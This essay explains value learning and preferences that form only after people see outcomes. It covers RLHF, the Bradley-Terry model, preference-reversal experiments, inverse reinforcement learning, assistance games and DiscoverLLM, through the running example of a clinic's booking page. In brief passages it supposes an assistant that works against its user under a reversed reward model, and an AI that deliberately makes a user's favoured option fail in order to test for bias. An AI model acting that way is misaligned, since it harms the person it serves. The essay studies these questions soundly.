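# Preferences that form only after people see outcomes, and what AI systems should learn from them

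## How value learning works and what it assumes about preferences

Value learning is AI research that tries to infer what people want from what they say, choose, correct or rate, so that an AI system can act on it. Engineers need it because nobody can write down in code what makes an answer helpful or a design good. It is easiest to defend if people already have the preferences in question and their answers reflect them. But since the early 1970s, psychologists have collected evidence that people form many preferences only when someone asks about them or when they see a result. People disagree about what an AI system should learn from in that case.

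Suppose Ana runs a small clinic and asks an AI system to build a page where patients can book appointments. She says she wants it "simple". The system produces a plain page with a calendar and a form. Ana finds it cold and asks for photographs of the staff. The system adds them, and she puts the page online. After a month of use, she wants the next free appointment at the top and the photographs somewhere less in the way.

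Ana has now given the system three kinds of evidence. "Simple" is a prior statement, made before she had seen anything. Her complaint about the plain page is a reaction to a draft, meaning a partial or trial result that someone shows her to get her response. Her verdict after a month is a later reaction. Each suggests a different page. Software developers are familiar with clients like Ana, who recognise a requirement only when they see it.

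The first two kinds of evidence also conflict in real data. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used a public dataset called PRISM, in which 1,396 people first rated how much seven qualities of an AI's answers mattered to them, including factuality, creativity and safety, and then scored 29,347 answers from 21 language models. Features that the survey didn't ask about, such as length and formatting, were associated with the scores at least as strongly as the text measures that Chen and colleagues had designed to represent the seven qualities. People who rated a quality as important did favour models that other participants perceived as strong on it, but they didn't favour answers that did better on the text measure for it. If Ana fits this pattern, her word "simple" would be a fair guide to the impression she hopes the page will make, but not to how many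 fields the form should have.

### From comparisons to a reward

The best-known form of value learning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three basic steps. First, engineers train a language model to follow instructions. Next, people compare pairs of outputs for the same request, and the engineers use those comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a request and an output and returns a single number. Finally, the language model generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of output more likely.

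RLHF is now only one stage in making a language model useful. Where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics, developers train directly on the result of that check. They use RLHF for matters like style, including the look of Ana's page, where there is nothing to check against. Inverse reinforcement learning, an older method, infers a reward from someone's behaviour. It addresses the same underlying problem, though the two fields have developed largely separately.

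The usual way to turn comparisons into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each option a score r and sets the probability that a judge prefers A to B at

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB))).

The formula depends only on the gap between the scores. With no gap, it gives 50%. With a gap of 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, so the formula gives 1/1.37, or about 73%. A gap of 2 gives about 88%.

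Training works in the opposite direction, from choices to scores. For each comparison, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the rater's choice. If the model scored the page with photographs one point above the plain page, the penalty is 0.31 when the rater picks the photographs and 1.31 when the rater picks the plain page. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the total penalty over the whole dataset. If 73 raters in 100 pick the photographs, the two scores end up about one point apart.

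The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each option has an underlying strength and that choices are, in Lambert's words, a "noisy reflection" of it. The formula cannot represent any other reason for choices to vary. Suppose Ana always picks the page with photographs when asked which looks better, and always picks the plain page when asked which is easier to use. If a dataset pools equal numbers of these answers without recording the questions, the model fits equal strengths to the two pages. It would give the same result for a rater who has no opinion and tosses a coin, and for one who has thought hard and likes both pages equally.

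Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, break the reasoning behind RLHF into three assumptions: each person has a preference about the output, the task captures that preference, and disagreement between people is noise, so pooling their answers recovers the true signal. They think this reasoning works tolerably when raters understand the criterion in the same way, already hold views, and use an interface that doesn't distort those views. A choice between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one probably meets these conditions.

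One PRISM participant scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock offer of help, three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude, an answer from someone who has no opinion on the matter. The case is extreme, and they were looking for inconsistency. Of 683 pairs of near-identical items that the same person had scored twice, only 136, about one in five, differed by 15 points or more. The evidence against the third assumption is a bigger problem for engineers. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful various prompts were, the less consistent raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, and errors that lean in one direction don't cancel out with more data. Removing the inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but it isn't yet known whether that would produce a better reward model.

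### Two ways of asking, two rankings

The second assumption, that the task captures the preference, depends on what decision theorists call procedure invariance, which requires that equivalent ways of asking give the same ranking of options. For example, a pan balance and a spring scale rank two stones by weight in the same order. The classic evidence that preferences sometimes violate procedure invariance comes from Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971).

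In one experiment, 173 students were shown pairs of bets, each with a safe bet and a long shot, and picked the one they would rather play. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The two pay almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. About an hour later, the students saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell a ticket to play each one. Anyone with a settled ranking should put the higher price on the bet they picked. But when students had picked the safe bet, they priced the long shot higher about 83% of the time, and 127 of the 173 did so every time. When they had picked the long shot, they priced the safe bet higher only about 6% of the time.

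Random slips can't fully explain these contradictions. Suppose each student truly prefers one of the bets but sometimes slips, at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. Let p be the probability that a student truly prefers the safe bet. The frequencies of the four possible combinations of answers then determine p(1 − p), which comes out at 0.295 in this experiment. That is impossible, because p(1 − p) can't exceed 0.25. Indifference doesn't explain the contradictions either, because students marked how strongly they felt about each choice and felt just as strongly about the ones they later contradicted.

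Because these bets were imaginary, Lichtenstein and Slovic tested another 14 students one at a time, using a roulette wheel and real winnings, and reminded them of their earlier answers before they gave their final ones. Six students reversed their preference every time they had chosen the safe bet, and five did so some of the time.

Eleven of the 14 were then interviewed to talk them out of this inconsistency, and two of them refused to change anything. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's transcript of one interview, a student always chose the safe bet but priced it at 400 points and the long shot at 550. Lichtenstein shows him what economists call a money pump. She sells him the long shot for 550, swaps it for the safe bet, which he prefers, and buys that back for 401. He has lost 149 points and holds neither bet, and she can start again. He sees the problem at once, laughs, and agrees that he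 might change something. But he says he would cut his price for the long shot to 399 only to "make myself look rational", and that he wouldn't be happier playing it.

Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people price a bet differently from how they choose between two. Someone naming a price starts from the amount to win and lowers it, usually not far enough, so the $16 largely determines the price. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point and gives more weight to the odds.

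Another possible explanation is that people's preferences are circular (they prefer the safe bet to the long shot, the long shot to some sum of cash, and that same cash to the safe bet), in which case the method of asking would not be the cause. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, tested this by also offering people a sum of cash between their prices for the two bets. Anyone who had priced the long shot above that sum but then chose the cash over the long shot had overpriced it. Only 10% of the reversals were circular. The other 90% were failures of procedure invariance, mostly overpriced long shots.

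The economists Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, ran experiments openly designed to discredit the psychologists' work, but the reversals persisted. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, reports that raising the stakes and laying cash out on the desk didn't eliminate them either, but a market setting with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency eventually did. Practice may help people find a ranking they already had, or the penalties may train them to adopt one. Either way, Ana gets no such practice, because she is commissioning only one booking page.

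AI training data have the same problem. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared ratings from 1 to 7 for individual answers with separate head-to-head choices between the same answers. The two methods disagreed in about 60% of comparisons, but that figure overstates the problem because most of the disagreements involved a tie under one method and a winner under the other. The methods produced opposite winners in 14.2% of 500 human comparisons, or roughly a third of the cases in which both produced a winner. People also disagree with one another on this task. A fourth annotator agreed with the majority of three only 62.7% of the time, counting half an agreement when just one side called a tie.

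Whether people are asked for ratings or choices can determine which AI system they appear to prefer. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on an AI annotator's ratings and another on its choices, then used each to pick the best of 64 candidate answers. When human judges made head-to-head choices, the choice-trained system improved on the base model by 11.2 percentage points and the ratings-trained system by 5.3. When the judges gave ratings instead, the order narrowly reversed, with improvements of 4.3 points for the choice-trained system and 5 for the ratings-trained one.

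### Three umpires

Tversky and Thaler (1990) compare three views of preference to three baseball umpires, who rule each pitch a ball or a strike. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them. On this view, people have values before anyone asks, much as they have a body temperature, and report them with some error. The second calls them as they are. On this view, people simply know what they prefer, as they know the multiplication table. The third says they "ain't nothing till I call them". On this view, asking people for a preference helps to create it. Tversky and Thaler thought the research on preference reversals fitted the third view best.

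The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people's choices are noisy evidence of preferences they already have. If that is right, engineers can study the errors and correct for them. If people instead form preferences when asked to choose, there may be no earlier preference to recover. Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments with bets don't establish this for every preference. They matched each pair of bets closely in average payoff, so the results are most informative about near ties. Slovic applies the constructive view to complex and perhaps unfamiliar options, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments, and a first booking page is probably unfamiliar enough for that view to apply.

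### What can happen when Ana sees the page

Ana looks at the plain draft and asks for staff photographs. At least four different things could lie behind that request.

Perhaps she learned the fact that a bare calendar would look like every other clinic's. In that case, she cares about the same things as before, and someone could have got the same request by telling her that fact, without showing her anything.

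Or she may have found words for a preference she already had. Many of her patients are nervous, and she has always wanted them to feel that they know the person who will treat them. "Simple" was the closest word she could think of. If the system had asked her on the first day whether patients should see who will treat them, she would have said yes immediately.

She may instead have formed a new preference, which would be a clear example of a constructed preference. In that case, she had no view about photographs before she saw the draft, and nothing else she cared about implied one. She looked at the page, thought it over and decided she wanted them. A different draft might have led her to a different but equally sensible conclusion.

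Last, seeing the draft may have changed what she wanted. She did want a bare page and would have been content with one. But the draft had an empty grey circle beside each doctor's name, and after looking at them for ten minutes she felt that a page without faces was unfinished. Her new preference is real, but it replaced the old one without her having a reason to change.

The system gets the same request in each case but should respond differently. If Ana found words for a preference she already had, the system can apply it to her reminder emails, which should probably name the doctor too. If she formed a new preference about this one page, applying it to the emails would be a guess. If the grey circles in the draft caused the preference, someone should ask whether they belonged there at all.

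Three positions on value learning disagree here. On the first, Ana has stable values, meaning things she cares about before anyone asks and across wordings and occasions, and the system should infer them from her uneven answers. Learning facts and finding words are the usual events on this view. Supporters of the second would show her drafts early, expect her to find words for some wants and form others while looking at the page, and count both. Supporters of the third would wait until she has lived with the result and give that verdict the most weight, whichever of the four events produced it. Experiments can help show which event is usual, but they can't decide alone which should count. Even if drafts mostly change people, we would need a further argument to say whether Ana should get the page she wanted before or the one she wants now.

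## The first position: infer the stable values beneath people's answers

Ana asked for a simple page, got one, and was surprised that she didn't like it. Supporters of the first position think surprises like this favour their view. Ana had expected to like the page, and she could only be wrong about that if there was already some fact about what she would like. On this view, she had a mistaken belief about her own values, and seeing the draft corrected it.

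*We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) builds a theory on this idea. It treats a person's values as a structure in the mind, and what they say, choose and enjoy as imperfect guides to it. Wentworth and Lorell notice that people say "I thought I wanted X", which describes a belief, when they could just say that their urges have changed. So people seem to have beliefs about their own values, which they revise. Facts about the world don't by themselves tell anyone what to value, so it isn't obvious what evidence could correct those beliefs. Wentworth and Lorell's answer is reward, meaning the brain's signals of pleasure or disgust, which is evidence about a person's values in roughly the way that a thermometer reading is evidence of a fever.

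Their example is a person eating escamoles for the first time. They taste good, so the diner concludes that escamoles are worth having. Then someone mentions that they are ant larvae, and the diner feels disgusted and lowers their estimate of how good escamoles are. Someone else says they are very healthy, and the estimate rises without any new feeling, because the diner already values health. The diner then realizes that people have a built-in aversion to putting insects in their mouths, so they would have felt disgusted whether or not escamoles conflicted with anything they valued. The disgust is therefore weak evidence, and the diner reverses part of the earlier reduction. Statisticians call this explaining away. Similarly, wet pavement suggests rain, but less strongly once you notice a sprinkler.

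This is an attractive account of how someone can be wrong about what they want, but the evidence for it is mostly the way people talk. Ana would probably say "I realised I wanted faces" whether she had discovered an old preference or formed a new one ten minutes earlier. Explaining away a reaction also requires the diner to know already which reactions come from their values. The diner decides that disgust at insects doesn't, but another diner could feel the same disgust and count not eating insects among the things they care about.

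### Inferring values from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning automates a similar inference from the outside. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds behaviour that earns a lot of it. The inverse method, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. To do this, a researcher has to assume something about how people turn what they want into what they do. The usual assumption, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe and criticise, is that people are noisily rational:

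P(choice) ∝ exp(β × expected value of the choice).

The number β measures how reliably someone picks the better option. At zero they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best. With two options and β set to 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula again.

Noisy rationality leaves out systematic error. If a man who wants to give up smoking buys a packet every morning for a year, a model that only allows for noise would treat the 365 purchases as overwhelming evidence that he values smoking. In 2015 Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman tried to fix this by modelling specific human flaws, such as impatience, and inferring them together with the person's preferences. A model that allows for impatience gives less weight to the man's purchases and more to any packet he throws away.

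A current version of this idea works on RLHF. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, assume that people have true preferences that biases can hide. They ask a language model how likely it is that a given choice reflects a bias, and use the answer, D, to give each comparison its own β:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))).

θ is the chance of bias at which the discount becomes substantial, and k sets how sharply the discount grows around that point. For example, if k is 10 and θ is 0.5, a choice with a 10% chance of bias gets a β of 0.98. A choice with a 90% chance gets a β of 0.02, so it hardly affects the reward model.

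Horter and colleagues tested this on questions designed to trigger some 30 known biases. Their simulated annotators marked the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. Models trained on these labels with a fixed β gave the right answer only about 1.7% of the time. With the adjusted β, the figure was 67.6%, compared with 42.4% before this training. So the correction can work very well if something can recognise the bias. The gain was more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judging model detected with over 85% accuracy, but almost zero for the four that it detected at close to chance.

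These questions also have right answers. In one, people rate "Linda is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller", although the first statement cannot be more probable than the second. Questions about staff photographs have no comparable right answer. Horter and colleagues recognise that letting a language model overrule what people say risks paternalism, and reply that they do so only where long-running experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. That is a good defence for the Linda problem, but a much weaker one for a case like Lichtenstein and Slovic's bets, where the experiments show that two answers conflict but not which of them is wrong.

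### When the person helps, and when the person is still learning

Someone who knows that a system is trying to learn from them can act in ways that teach it. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, a person and an AI assistant share one reward, but only the person knows what it is. Researchers now usually call this setup an assistance game. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes the pair's best strategy, in which the person acts partly to teach and the assistant treats each action as meant to inform it. Ana might drag a photograph to the very top of the page, higher than she wants it, because she knows the system will interpret the move as a signal.

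Working out these strategies takes a lot of computation. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* gives exact solutions only for problems where the assistant can resolve its uncertainty in a single step. Earlier experiments mostly used toy worlds with at most about ten possible goals, whereas *AssistanceZero* (2025) trained an assistant in a version of Minecraft with around 10^400. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) proves that, in the online version it studies, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than about 63% of what the best joint strategy would achieve, unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false.

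The more serious difficulty for Ana is that an assistance game assumes the person knows the reward from the start and only has to communicate it, and she doesn't know hers from the start. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies someone who is still learning what they like, such as a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. The viewer experiences how good each film is, but the system sees only which films they watched.

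How much the system can recover depends on how the viewer learns. If we know only that the viewer's choices become, on average, as good as always picking the best genre, the system can do well at identifying the favourite by guessing the genre they watched last. But no method can reliably recover how much they like the other genres, because someone who has settled on thrillers may behave the same way whether comedies come a close second or a distant last. If the viewer instead keeps picking each genre at a rate that reflects their current opinion of it, and those opinions converge on the truth, the system can use those rates to estimate how much they like every genre.

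This is the closest thing so far to a mathematical version of Wentworth and Lorell's picture. But it assumes that a fixed true reward exists and that the viewer's learning leads towards it, so it doesn't test whether real people are like that. Its guarantees also concern long sequences of choices, so they are more useful to a film service than to someone commissioning one web page.

### What a better-informed person would want

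Philosophers and economists also try to get beneath people's answers by asking what people would prefer if they knew more. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, distinguishes three versions of the view that a person's welfare consists in getting what they prefer. The first counts the preferences people actually have. The second counts informed preferences, which people can form from accurate information and careful judgment. The third, and most demanding, counts ideal preferences, which people would have with complete information and unlimited powers of thought.

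The problem with the ideal version is that an Ana who had absorbed every study of web design would be a different woman, and her tastes might have no bearing on what is good for the real Ana. The philosopher Peter Railton proposed asking what the idealised person would want for her ordinary self, as an adviser. Critics such as Don Loeb object that even then, someone so different may not be an authority on the ordinary person's good. Fumagalli rejects the ideal version as untenable and defends the informed one, which tolerates incomplete information and some inconsistency. How much information is enough can vary with the person and the choice. This flexibility makes the view more believable, but it leaves open whether Ana was informed enough when she said "simple", or only after she had seen a page.

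The most ambitious proposal of this sort in AI is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). It starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A hasn't helped him, because there is a good sense in which Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky calls this Fred's volition, and he proposed that a very powerful AI should act on humankind's volition, meaning what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree strongly enough. Arbital's later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, presents this as a goal for people who are already extremely confident that they can align an AI with a complicated target.

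Yudkowsky also describes three ways extrapolation can fail. Spread is unpredictability in what the person would end up wanting. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Muddle is self-contradiction, and his example is someone who wouldn't want a banana if they got one tomorrow but would complain if they didn't. Ana would be muddled if she wanted photographs whenever she saw a plain page and a plain page whenever she saw photographs. When spread and muddle are too great, Yudkowsky's AI is supposed to leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess. He also warns humans not to extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree. So even this very confident version of the first position allows that on some questions there may be no definite value to find.

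### One set of choices and two opposite rankings

Suppose the system shows Ana many pairs of pages for the clinic's different services. In each pair, page A has photographs and page B doesn't. For half the pairs, the system asks which page to keep, and she keeps A 80% of the time. For the other half, it asks which page to drop, and she drops B, leaving A, only 30% of the time. Dropping one of two pages is the same as keeping the other, so the wording must be affecting her answers.

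It helps to convert these percentages to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of choosing A divided by the chance of choosing B. In the Bradley–Terry model this number is the gap between the two scores. For 80% it is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, and for 30% it is ln(0.3/0.7), or −0.85. Now treat each number as the sum of the real value gap, v, and a push from the wording:

v + push from "keep" = 1.39

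v + push from "drop" = −0.85

There are two equations and three unknowns, so we need another assumption. If the two wordings have equal and opposite effects, v is the average of the two numbers, 0.27, and Ana would choose the photographs about 57% of the time when asked a neutral question, a slight preference.

But perhaps "keep" is the neutral question and only "drop" distorts her answers. Then v is 1.39 and she likes the photographs a lot. Or perhaps "drop" is neutral, in which case v is −0.85 and she would rather not have them. All three readings fit the data perfectly. More answers to the same two questions would make the 80% and the 30% more precise but wouldn't help us choose between the readings. A consistency test would detect the conflict without resolving it. A third wording adds an unknown along with an equation. Averaging over many wordings only works if someone has chosen a fair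 set. A system that asked "which should we keep?" in five equivalent ways and "which should we drop?" in one would put Ana's neutral rate at about 73%.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that even perfect knowledge of what a person would do in every situation is not enough by itself to determine what the person wants. They divide a person into a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases. Every possible reward function fits the person's behaviour, given a suitable planner, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces the same behaviour anyway.

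Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Three explanations of Ana are very short by this measure: she wants nothing, and behaves as she does regardless; she wants to do exactly what she does, and is perfectly rational; or she wants to avoid everything she does, and is perfectly anti-rational. Each needs only a description of her behaviour plus a line or two of code. The sensible explanation, in which she wants nervous patients to feel welcome and certain wordings sway her by certain amounts, has to specify all those amounts, so it is probably longer. Reversing the sign of both its reward and its planner gives another explanation of almost the same length, in which Ana wants the opposite and reliably fails to get it. An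 assistant that acted on this reversed explanation would work against her.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer, and they support this with informal arguments. The sign-reversal result is firmer, since it needs only a programming language in which a minus sign adds little to a program's length. They show that behaviour and a preference for simple explanations can't identify people's stable values, but not that people lack such values.

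### Ways to add what behaviour leaves out

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the situation is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where they went wrong, and they often agree, so they must share assumptions that didn't come from observation alone. An AI system could use such "normative assumptions" too. Some are easy to accept, such as the assumption that people aren't systematically trying to defeat their own aims. That rules out the sign-reversed Ana, but it doesn't help us choose among the three readings of her answers about photographs, because they all describe a fairly sensible person swayed by the wording. For that, we need an assumption about which question is fairer, which is much closer to what we wanted to find out.

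Another option is to look inside the person. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but Bob has been betting confidently, and she calls. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him, and takes his confidence as a sign that he has the one hand that beats hers. She calls in both cases, but if Alice ran on a computer program, the code would show whether she was using the cards or Bob's behaviour to judge her chances. This fits well with Wentworth and Lorell's view that values are a structure in the mind. But the variables in a brain aren't labelled, so someone would first have to work out what each part represents.

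Experiments can also reveal things that observation cannot. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who repeatedly chooses among options that either succeed or fail, while an AI system sees only the choices. Suppose the user mistakes half of all failures for successes. An option that works 40% of the time will seem to work 70% of the time, and the system cannot tell this user from an unbiased one whose option really does work 70% of the time, however long it watches. But if the user has confirmation bias, and dismisses failures more readily the more they already believe in an option, the system can detect the bias by forcing the favoured option to fail several times in a row. An unbiased user will give up on the option, while a biased user who is confident enough in it will keep choosing it. The test depends on this link between bias and belief,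 and it can reveal nothing about some constant distortions. It also requires the system to sabotage the person it is supposed to be helping, at least for a while.

The most natural remedy is to show Ana her "keep" and "drop" answers side by side and ask her which were mistakes. This respects her authority, and often it will settle the matter. But her verdict may also depend on how she is asked. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky argued with people about which choices were rational, and some of them changed their minds. They also cite evidence that even the order of questions alters how people assess their own values. And people can agree to a correction without endorsing it, like Lichtenstein and Slovic's student, who would have changed his price only to look rational. If Ana gave the same verdict however she was asked, that would be much better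 evidence than her original choices.

### The dispute over an inner rational agent

Economists are having a similar argument about public policy. They traditionally measure welfare by how far people get what they prefer, which is difficult when preferences change with the wording of a question. Many behavioural economists therefore treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without those mistakes. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise this practice in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They take the name "preference purification" from the philosopher Daniel Hausman.

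One of their examples closely resembles bias correction in AI. Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker imagined a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient using only the patient's inconsistent answers to an old survey. They proposed fitting a psychological model to the answers, with parameters for loss aversion and for misjudging probabilities, then setting those parameters to their "unbiased" values and using the corrected model to choose the treatment. If they could have interviewed the patient beforehand, they would have asked the patient to reconsider the inconsistent answers.

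Infante and colleagues reply with the example of a 1990 experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler. Students who chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who had been given the mug first, and were asked about selling it back, valued it at $7.12. Both groups faced the same decision about what to take home. The difference looks irrational, but it doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. There is also no single obvious way to choose a value in between. If owning the mug raises its value by the same amount that not owning it lowers it, the underlying value is $5.12. If the two effects are equal in proportion instead, it is about $4.71.

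They argue that purification presupposes an inner rational agent with coherent preferences, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts them. To test this, they invent SuperReasoner, who has perfect attention, information, memory and self-control but otherwise shares the feelings of an ordinary man called Joe. In a cafeteria, Joe takes the cake or the fruit, whichever is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner knows everything about the health effects of the fruit and the pleasure of the cake, but those facts may not determine which he should choose. If they don't, he makes no error by following the same inclination as Joe. Correcting Joe's mistakes would then leave his choices just as dependent on the layout of the counter.

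I find this persuasive about cake, and Infante and colleagues don't claim that it applies everywhere.

When energy suppliers sell an identical product under complicated tariffs, people often choose a more expensive tariff. Nobody objects to calling this a mistake, because the tariffs can be ranked objectively by price. Fred's diamond is a similar case.

Defenders of purification have mostly denied that they need the inner agent. Hausman objected to how his view had been portrayed, and in *On the Econ within*, their reply to him, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) accept that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they had criticised. *The Econ within or the Econ above* distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how someone reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their preferences fit together. An economist can use structural rationality as an outside standard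 for correcting someone's preferences without supposing that there is a perfect reasoner inside them. Fumagalli also rejects the inner-agent objection, and his informed preferences don't have to be perfectly consistent.

These replies answer the psychological complaint better than they explain the mug example. To be consistent, a student who gives both prices must abandon at least one, but consistency doesn't determine which. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* identifies the choice theorists face here. They can infer what is good for people by requiring preferences that don't vary with context, or by treating the consumer as sovereign.

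Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel suggested a more modest rule, which is to respect the preferences that hold in every context and "live with whatever ambiguity remains". Someone who values a mug at $3.12 when asked one way and $7.12 when asked another would choose the mug over $2, and $10 over the mug, either way. Between $3.12 and $7.12 the rule gives no ranking, which is why Infante and colleagues call it rather unhelpful. It may suit an AI assistant better than it suits an economist. A cost–benefit analysis needs a single figure for the mug, but a system building a booking page can leave the question of the photographs open and show Ana something else.

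## The second position: elicit preferences by showing drafts

Supporters of the second position would have shown Ana several pages from the start. They think asking her what she wants only works if she already has an answer. If the system asks what feeling the page should give her patients and she has never thought about it, rewording the question won't help. But she can look at two pages and say straight away that one feels cold.

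*DISCOVERLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson. The user finds the draft too formal and suggests "maybe a unique tone?", but has no idea what kind when the assistant asks. The assistant then writes one essay that is too emotional and a calmer one that is too distant. The user has to reject these drafts before working out, several turns later, that the essay should reveal something personal but keep its emotions in check.

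Asking people what they prefer can also mislead a system, because people who have no preference often state one anyway. Viappiani, Faltings and Pu (2011), in *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions*, imagine a student looking for somewhere to live. She wants a low rent, no furniture and a short trip to the university, but she doesn't care whether she gets a room, a studio or an apartment. A housing website asks which of the three she prefers. She reasons that apartments are usually unfurnished and says "apartment". The site then recommends an apartment 14 minutes from the university over an unfurnished studio that would have suited her better, at the same rent and only five minutes away. Checking her answers for consistency might not reveal the problem, because she could well say "apartment" every time.

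Kim and colleagues also draw on studies of designers and writers, who tend to work out what they need while trying possible solutions. Software developers build prototypes partly for this reason. On this view, Ana's vagueness on the first day is normal, and the system should plan for it.

### How DiscoverLLM models a user

Kim and colleagues used this idea to train language models. Nobody can directly observe whether a draft has helped a real user work out what they want, so Kim and colleagues had no obvious signal to train on. They therefore built a simulated user, played by a language model, and fixed in advance all the preferences it would eventually have.

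At turn t, the user's intent state, Iₜ, is the set of requirements they are aware of. There is also a set of refinements, R(Iₜ), which are more specific requirements that the user hasn't formed yet but would adopt if they came up. After the assistant's response, the state updates by this rule:

Iₜ₊₁ = Iₜ ∪ {the refinements in R(Iₜ) that the response engages}

A response engages a refinement if it includes a direct question about it or something that satisfies it. If it engages none, the user is no clearer about what they want than before. The user can only voice requirements already in Iₜ, so they can't ask for something they haven't discovered.

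The requirements form trees that run from broad to specific, and the user normally discovers a requirement only after the one above it. To make the trees, Kim and colleagues started with finished stories, articles and drawings. They had a language model list the specific requirements that each work met, then make the list vaguer step by step. Each work produced an average of about 27 requirements in five or six trees.

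The assistant earns one point for each newly discovered requirement and loses up to one point for length:

reward = newly discovered requirements − min(0.001 × excess tokens, 1)

A token is a word or part of a word, and in most of the training the excess began after 250 of them.

Suppose a user asks for a poem with an animal in it. Their tree runs from "an animal" to "a pet" to "a cat", but so far they have discovered only "an animal". The assistant writes a short poem about a dog. The user realises that they want a pet, and the assistant earns a point. The user still can't say "a cat", so they ask for "maybe another type of pet?" The assistant asks what type of pet and earns nothing, because the user doesn't know.

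Near misses also help, because each one adds 0.25 towards a threshold that the simulator picks at random between 0 and 1. If the threshold for "a cat" is 0.6, the dog brings the user to 0.25, and when the assistant next suggests a rabbit and a parrot, the total rises to 0.75. The idea of a cat is now "emerging", so the user can hint at it, perhaps by asking for a more independent pet. The assistant then writes a poem about a cat, the user recognises what they wanted, and the assistant earns another point. If that response is 450 tokens long, the penalty is 0.2.

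The question "Would you like a cat?" would have earned the same point as the poem, because the simulator treats a question that names the right option like a draft that includes it. In this model, the assistant has to show the user something concrete, which it can do with a question or a draft. The study of human users in *Is That Clear?* (2026) uses questions of this kind, each offering two options with a benefit and a downside.

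### Results with simulated and real users

Kim and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, on creative writing, technical writing and drawing. They then ran five-turn conversations with simulated users built from 100 new works for each task. The discovery score is the percentage of requirements that the user had discovered by the end, excluding those that every model uncovered and those that none did.

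They compared the results with the original models and with the same models instructed to help users discover what they want. For Llama, they also included the model from *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025), which had learned mainly to ask clarifying questions.

| Model and task | Best comparison model | Best DiscoverLLM version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, creative writing | 38.2 | 42.4 |
| Llama, technical writing | 49.1 | 49.0 |
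| Llama, drawing | 45.6 | 51.6 |
| Qwen, creative writing | 39.0 | 45.2 |
| Qwen, technical writing | 41.3 | 48.2 |
| Qwen, drawing | 47.0 | 48.9 |

Training helped in five of the six cases, though picking the best of three or four trained versions for each row makes DiscoverLLM look slightly better than it is. The finished work improved less. In creative writing, the best Qwen version met 33.7% of the users' most specific requirements, while the best comparison model met 30.8%.

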